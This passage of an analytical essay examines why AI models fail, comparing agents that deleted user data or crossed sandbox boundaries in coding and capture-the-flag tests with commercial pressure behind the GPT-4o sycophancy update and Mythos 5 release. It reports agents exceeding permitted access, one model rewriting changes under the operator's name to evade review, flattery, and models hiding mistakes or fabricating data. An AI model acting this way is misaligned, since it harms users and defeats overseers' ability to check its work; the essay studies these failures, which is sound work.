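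In these cases, as in the hacking incidents, the agent had access to something valuable and continued with its task when it should have stopped or checked. Opus 4.7 also appears to have deleted a user's account while looking for its flag. But nobody had asked the coding agents to attack anything, and they harmed the people they were working for rather than strangers. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the Gemini deletion began with an error of observation, while the Replit deletion looks more like an error of decision-making. Neither required an elaborate argument that the data was fake.

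Anthropic's sandbox tests provide some evidence on whether recklessness carries over to ordinary programming. The tests gave the agent tasks in software engineering, data work and system maintenance that it could not finish without probing or breaking through a boundary.

| Model | Tried to cross the boundary in a coding task | Severely harmful action in capture-the-flag |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 27% |
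| Claude Mythos 5 | 59% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0% | 33% |

Models also cross boundaries in coding tasks, so the problem isn't confined to capture-the-flag hacking exercises. But the models rank quite differently on the two tests. Sonnet 4.6 crossed boundaries most often in the coding tasks but was far less likely than Mythos 5 to take severe actions in the hacking exercises. Mythos 5.1 never crossed a boundary in the coding tasks but took a severe action in a third of the hacking exercises. If a single tendency caused both kinds of failure, we would expect the rankings to be more similar, although differences in how the tests work could also explain why they differ.

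The deletions and the attacks on outsiders are therefore probably related failures with partly different causes. Restricting what the agent can reach would have limited the damage in both, as a temporary copy protected the live records in the deletion that Wang and colleagues recreated. It is less clear whether the same training would help with both. A vendor could test this by training two versions of a model from one checkpoint, with and without the alignment environments, and giving both ordinary coding tasks on a disposable database that looks like a live one.

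## Commercial pressure and the decision to release

Anthropic released Mythos 5 without some of the training that might have reduced its biased reasoning, and OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts. Either company could have held its model back or released a different version. If commercial pressure drove these choices, it is a root cause of the failures, even though it affects a model only through people's decisions.

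### How pressure reaches a model

A training team may add a reward signal that favours answers people like, as OpenAI did with users' thumbs-up clicks. Managers may skip a test nobody has had time to build, cut testing short to meet a release date, or overrule a tester's warning. Given two versions of a model, they may ship the one customers will enjoy more. Commercial pressure can come from problems with the product as well as from a rival's launch. For example, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort because the tool sometimes seemed to freeze, and users then found its work worse.

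A simple model of the decision shows why outsiders struggle to tell pressure from honest error. Suppose a company releases a model whenever

p × L < B,

where p is the managers' estimate of the chance of a serious flaw, L is the loss such a flaw would cause, and B is the benefit of releasing now instead of after more testing. To take invented numbers, let p be 10%, L be 50 and B be 4. The expected loss is 5, so the company waits. If a rival announces a launch and B rises to 8, the company releases. But it also releases if B stays at 4 and the managers sincerely put p at 5%, because the expected loss is then only 2.5. The public sees the same release and the same failure either way. Pressure can also lower p, since managers who are keen to ship may avoid the test that would reveal the flaw or make light of a vague warning.

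Commercial pressure is also the hardest cause to test. Every large vendor is under it, so the recurrence of a failure across vendors is no better evidence for pressure than for shared training text or methods. Pressure can even explain opposite decisions, since a company might rush a release to beat a rival or delay one to avoid a scandal. Evidence for it therefore has to come from particular decisions and what the people making them knew.

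### The GPT-4o decision

According to OpenAI, its automated tests of the April 2025 update looked good, as did an A/B test that tracked ratings and usage among a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were about its tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy evaluation, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. The company relied on the positive test results and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

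Later reporting makes the launch look somewhat less like an honest error than these facts suggest. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that by April the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure of success. Staff tested several candidates for the update. Users preferred the answers from one, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees.

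The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, Model Behavior, then tried HH and found it too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Their account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but both could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. The employees may also remember the warning as clearer than it was, since they were recalling it after a public failure. If they are right, the managers could have learned exactly what was worrying the testers.

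OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, but it could have had one by 2025, since Anthropic had built one in 2022. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was already working on its own. OpenAI also had some reason to doubt that daily use meant users were benefiting. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it had surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This is only a correlation, and lonely people may use chatbots more, but it means that a high return rate can include people who are doing badly.

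Commercial pressure seems more likely to have influenced the April decision through the company's choice of measures than through a deadline or a rival's launch. Neither OpenAI's account nor the newspaper's mentions either of those forcing the decision. The managers appear to have believed their numbers, but a company that depended less on frequent use would probably have given some of those numbers less weight.

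OpenAI can less easily plead ignorance for its next decision, which was to replace HH with GG, the version from late March. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore reduced the flattery without ending it. The decision is partly excusable, because the previous version is the usual choice in an emergency and OpenAI still had no test for comparing the two, but it knowingly left a flattering model as the default.

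The clearest written evidence of pressure comes from later that year. In August OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said the safer model was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. GPT-5.1 followed in November, and people soon complained that it was overfamiliar. OpenAI had probably made most of the choices that led to this before the memo, since a month is a short time in which to change a model.

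### Lawsuits and sworn testimony

Plaintiffs have alleged commercial pressure much more bluntly, though mostly about a different decision. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, are suing OpenAI. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that Altman brought the original launch of GPT-4o forward to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week. It also alleges that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time.

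The complaint also describes how the rush could have caused a particular failure. OpenAI allegedly had too little time to finish the Model Spec, its rulebook for ChatGPT's behaviour, and left contradictions in it. The model was supposed to refuse requests for help with self-harm, but also to assume good intentions and not ask users to clarify what they meant. Researchers could test whether this contradiction affects a model's answers to people in distress by comparing its answers under these rules with its answers under a corrected set. The test would not show whether the deadline caused the contradiction.

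If the allegations are true, the launch date determined how much testing took place, which is a very clear effect of commercial pressure. But they provide little evidence about the April 2025 update, because OpenAI trained and approved it almost a year later. Raine died two weeks before that update, so it cannot have contributed to his death.

The number of lawsuits can also give a false impression of how much evidence there is. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes the same allegation about the 2024 launch, including the single week of testing. Eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026, accusing it of insufficient testing and of using sycophancy to increase engagement, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states share the same lawyers, and large passages of their complaints are identical, so the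 complaints are closer to one source than to eight. Plaintiffs also have an incentive to describe a difficult trade-off as greed.

A sworn deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, carries more weight. According to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Dupré, 2026), Murati said Altman had told her, incorrectly, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. When asked whether she thought he was telling the truth, she said no. This is direct evidence that someone tried to avoid a safety check, but it comes from one witness, in a case brought by the owner of a rival AI company. It also doesn't establish why Altman said this or whether the model later failed.

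Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) places the April update at the end of a longer decline in OpenAI's safety work. In the preceding year, OpenAI had dissolved a safety team and lost many of its safety researchers. On 10 April the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing, and four days later the company launched GPT-4.1 before publishing a safety report. The timing suggests a connection, but the dissolved team worked on catastrophic risks, so keeping it might not have led to a test for flattery. Georgetown Law also quotes an OpenAI model designer who said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. That sounds like an ordinary mistake, which could also have happened without time pressure.

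### The two versions of Mythos 5

Anthropic has described the alternative it rejected, which makes its choice easier to follow. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early alignment environments, which teach a model when to stop. It trained a second version without them and with updated rewards that penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable. Anthropic expected customers to agree and released it.

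When Anthropic left the environments out, they were new and of doubtful quality, and it had weak evidence that they made the model lazy and hardly any evidence that they would help. After further experiments, Anthropic no longer thought the environments were particularly responsible for laziness, and it called leaving them out a mistake "stemming from imperfect information".

But imperfect information is only part of the explanation. Anthropic also wrote that it would not accept "this sort of compromise" in more powerful models, which suggests it knew it was giving something up for usability. It had some warning too, since iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reported that the company's own assessment had found occasional reckless actions. In one case the model tried to rewrite its code changes under the human operator's name to avoid a required second review. Anthropic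 (2026) nevertheless rated the alignment risk "very low" in the system card, the document describing the model and its tests. It may have judged that such actions were rare or would do little harm.

Two versions may differ in safety even when the gap between them is within the usual variation between runs, because a real difference of that size would be hard to detect. Anthropic seems to have treated the lack of clear evidence as a reason to choose the more usable version. It could have trained each version several times and compared the averages, but that would have taken time and computing power.

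We also can't be sure how much the choice contributed to the later incidents. When Anthropic showed that alignment environments reduced biased reasoning, it used a broader set than the rejected version had received. The released version also differed in its penalty for asking questions. A model trained to ask fewer questions might check less often whether a system is off limits, so the penalty could also have contributed to the incidents. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would need to train versions with both the environments and the penalty, with only one of them, and with neither.

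OpenAI gave favourable metrics more weight than testers' sense that something was off, while Anthropic gave employees' sense that a model was pleasant to use more weight than a small decline in the metrics. Both companies favoured the evidence for the more appealing model, as one would expect if commercial interest were influencing honest people's judgement. But we know about these decisions because they turned out badly, and the same companies may often have chosen the safer version without telling anyone.

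### Releases that companies delayed

On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

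The company was under commercial pressure that year. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) describes several missed monthly sales targets as Anthropic gained business customers. ChatGPT had also missed a goal of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. The decision on Astra is therefore good evidence that commercial pressure doesn't always prevail, and much better evidence than a company's statement about how strict it is.

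It also matches OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o episode to let problems such as deception block a launch even when A/B tests look good. If that new rule made the difference, then the rule in force in April 2025 was a root cause of the GPT-4o failure, and OpenAI could change it even if competition stayed the same. However, much else had changed. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in July, and managers may find it easier to stop a deceptive agent than an overly friendly chatbot.

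Delay can serve commercial interests too. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public while several American states investigated it, and another serious incident could have been very expensive. The delay was also fairly short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Without access to the internal discussion, we can't say whether OpenAI delayed out of concern for users or concern about a scandal.

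After its models attacked real systems, Anthropic paused its internal cyber evaluations until it had moved the high-risk ones to better-isolated machines, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It also paused some higher-risk training environments. These pauses slowed work on future models, which a company under competitive pressure would prefer to avoid. But they followed public incidents, so they are better evidence of how the company responds to a visible failure than of how it weighs a weak warning beforehand.

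### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offers a way to explain such decisions without assuming that managers were either reckless or unlucky. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. A seal in one of its booster rockets failed in cold weather, and seven astronauts died. A common explanation for the launch was that managers had knowingly sacrificed safety to keep to the schedule.

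Vaughan found a more gradual process. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the seals in ways the design did not allow for. Engineers studied the damage, judged the risk acceptable and flew again. When nothing terrible happened, they came to regard such damage as normal and made the next decision on that basis. She called this the normalisation of deviance. Schedule pressure contributed largely by shaping what people considered ordinary, so each decision could follow the rules and seem reasonable to the people making it. On her account, pressure and honest error can both be part of the same explanation.

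For her theory to fit the AI cases, there should be a standard, repeated departures from it that do no obvious harm, and a baseline that shifts as a result. The decision on Mythos 5 seems to fit at first. Anthropic had described milder biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier models, and it judged Mythos 5 partly by whether it scored about as well as a predecessor, Mythos Preview. If each model has to be only about as good as the last, small declines can add up.

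Anthropic's later measurements count against this reading. On its test of biased reasoning, Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4, clearly better than Mythos 5's 4.1, a difference the earlier evaluations had missed. The failure was at least partly due to a missing test, as at OpenAI, rather than to people growing used to a problem they could see.

The HH launch fits poorly too. The Model Spec set a standard against sycophancy in ChatGPT, and GG had already departed from it. But the Model Behavior team did not treat the flattery as normal, and few earlier decisions could have shifted the baseline. The return to GG fits better, because a version that Altman had called too sycophantic became acceptable after HH proved worse.

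The two cases are more alike in how people handled doubts. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer argued against flying in the cold, but they could not quantify the danger. NASA expected quantitative arguments, so the engineers' unease carried little weight. OpenAI's testers were in much the same position when their impressions conflicted with an A/B test.

Vaughan could trace how NASA had accepted damage on one flight after another. For AI vendors, the public record consists mostly of releases that went wrong, which isn't enough to show gradual drift. The theory plausibly explains parts of these decisions, but testing it properly would require the records of several uneventful launches.

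### How to isolate the effect of pressure

An obvious approach is to compare rushed releases with unrushed ones. Researchers would need to define "rushed" before looking at the outcomes, perhaps by how many planned tests the vendor had finished or how few days separated the final version from its release. They would also need many releases. Suppose 10% of unrushed releases and 30% of rushed ones lead to a serious failure. By the same rule of thumb as for Claude's evaluations, detecting that difference requires about

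16 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.2² = 64

releases of each kind. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so researchers would have to pool data from several vendors over several years.

Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for language models, but a study of drug approvals could serve as a template. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs the American regulator approved shortly before its review deadlines had more safety problems later than drugs approved at other times, although staff at the regulator disputed the data. Because the law had set the deadlines in advance, the drugs themselves are less likely to explain both the timing and the problems. A vendor's launch dates are more flexible, but researchers could use a rival's announcement in place of a legal deadline if the vendor did not know of it when planning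 its testing.

Near misses would show how often pressure was present without causing a failure. Overruling testers once is weak evidence of recklessness if they have vague doubts before half of all launches and nearly all of those launches go well, but much stronger evidence if they rarely object and are usually right when they do. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes or making up data and set out how it would report such incidents in future. Disclosures like these would be more useful for studying pressure if they included postponed launches and warnings that proved false.

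Internal documents could show what managers believed before they knew the outcome. In July 2025, Georgetown Law was still asking who had authorised the GPT-4o update and what results it had needed to achieve. Legal proceedings may now provide answers. Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices* reports that a group of states has demanded documents from the company about, among other things, "sycophantic" behaviour. The most useful records would show which alternatives managers considered, who chose the release date, and whether anyone estimated what the company would lose by waiting. Investigators should request the same records for a few successful launches, since managers may have discussed competition before those too.

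A model can become sycophantic without commercial pressure on its developer. OLMo 3 became sycophantic during training, although the nonprofit that developed it, the Allen Institute for AI, does not depend on daily users. So did Apertus, which Swiss public institutions developed. Commercial pressure may still have contributed indirectly to OLMo 3's sycophancy, because it learned partly from the answers of commercial models, whose developers depended on customers.

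Commercial pressure should produce different failures at different companies, depending on what their customers pay for. A company that relies on people returning to chat would be more likely to release models that flatter users. One that sells mainly to programmers would be more likely to release agents that continue with a task when they should stop or ask. The GPT-4o and Mythos 5 decisions fit this prediction, but two cases are far too few to confirm it, especially since OpenAI's agents have also acted outside their permitted limits.

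A vendor could also run an experiment on its own staff, giving two groups of experienced reviewers the same test results for a model and asking whether to release it. Only one group would be told about a rival's launch and the model's effect on daily use. If that group approved the model more often, the difference in approval rates would measure how much the commercial information changed the decision. The vendor could repeat the experiment with models whose flaws it already knows, to see whether the group given the commercial information also missed more flaws.
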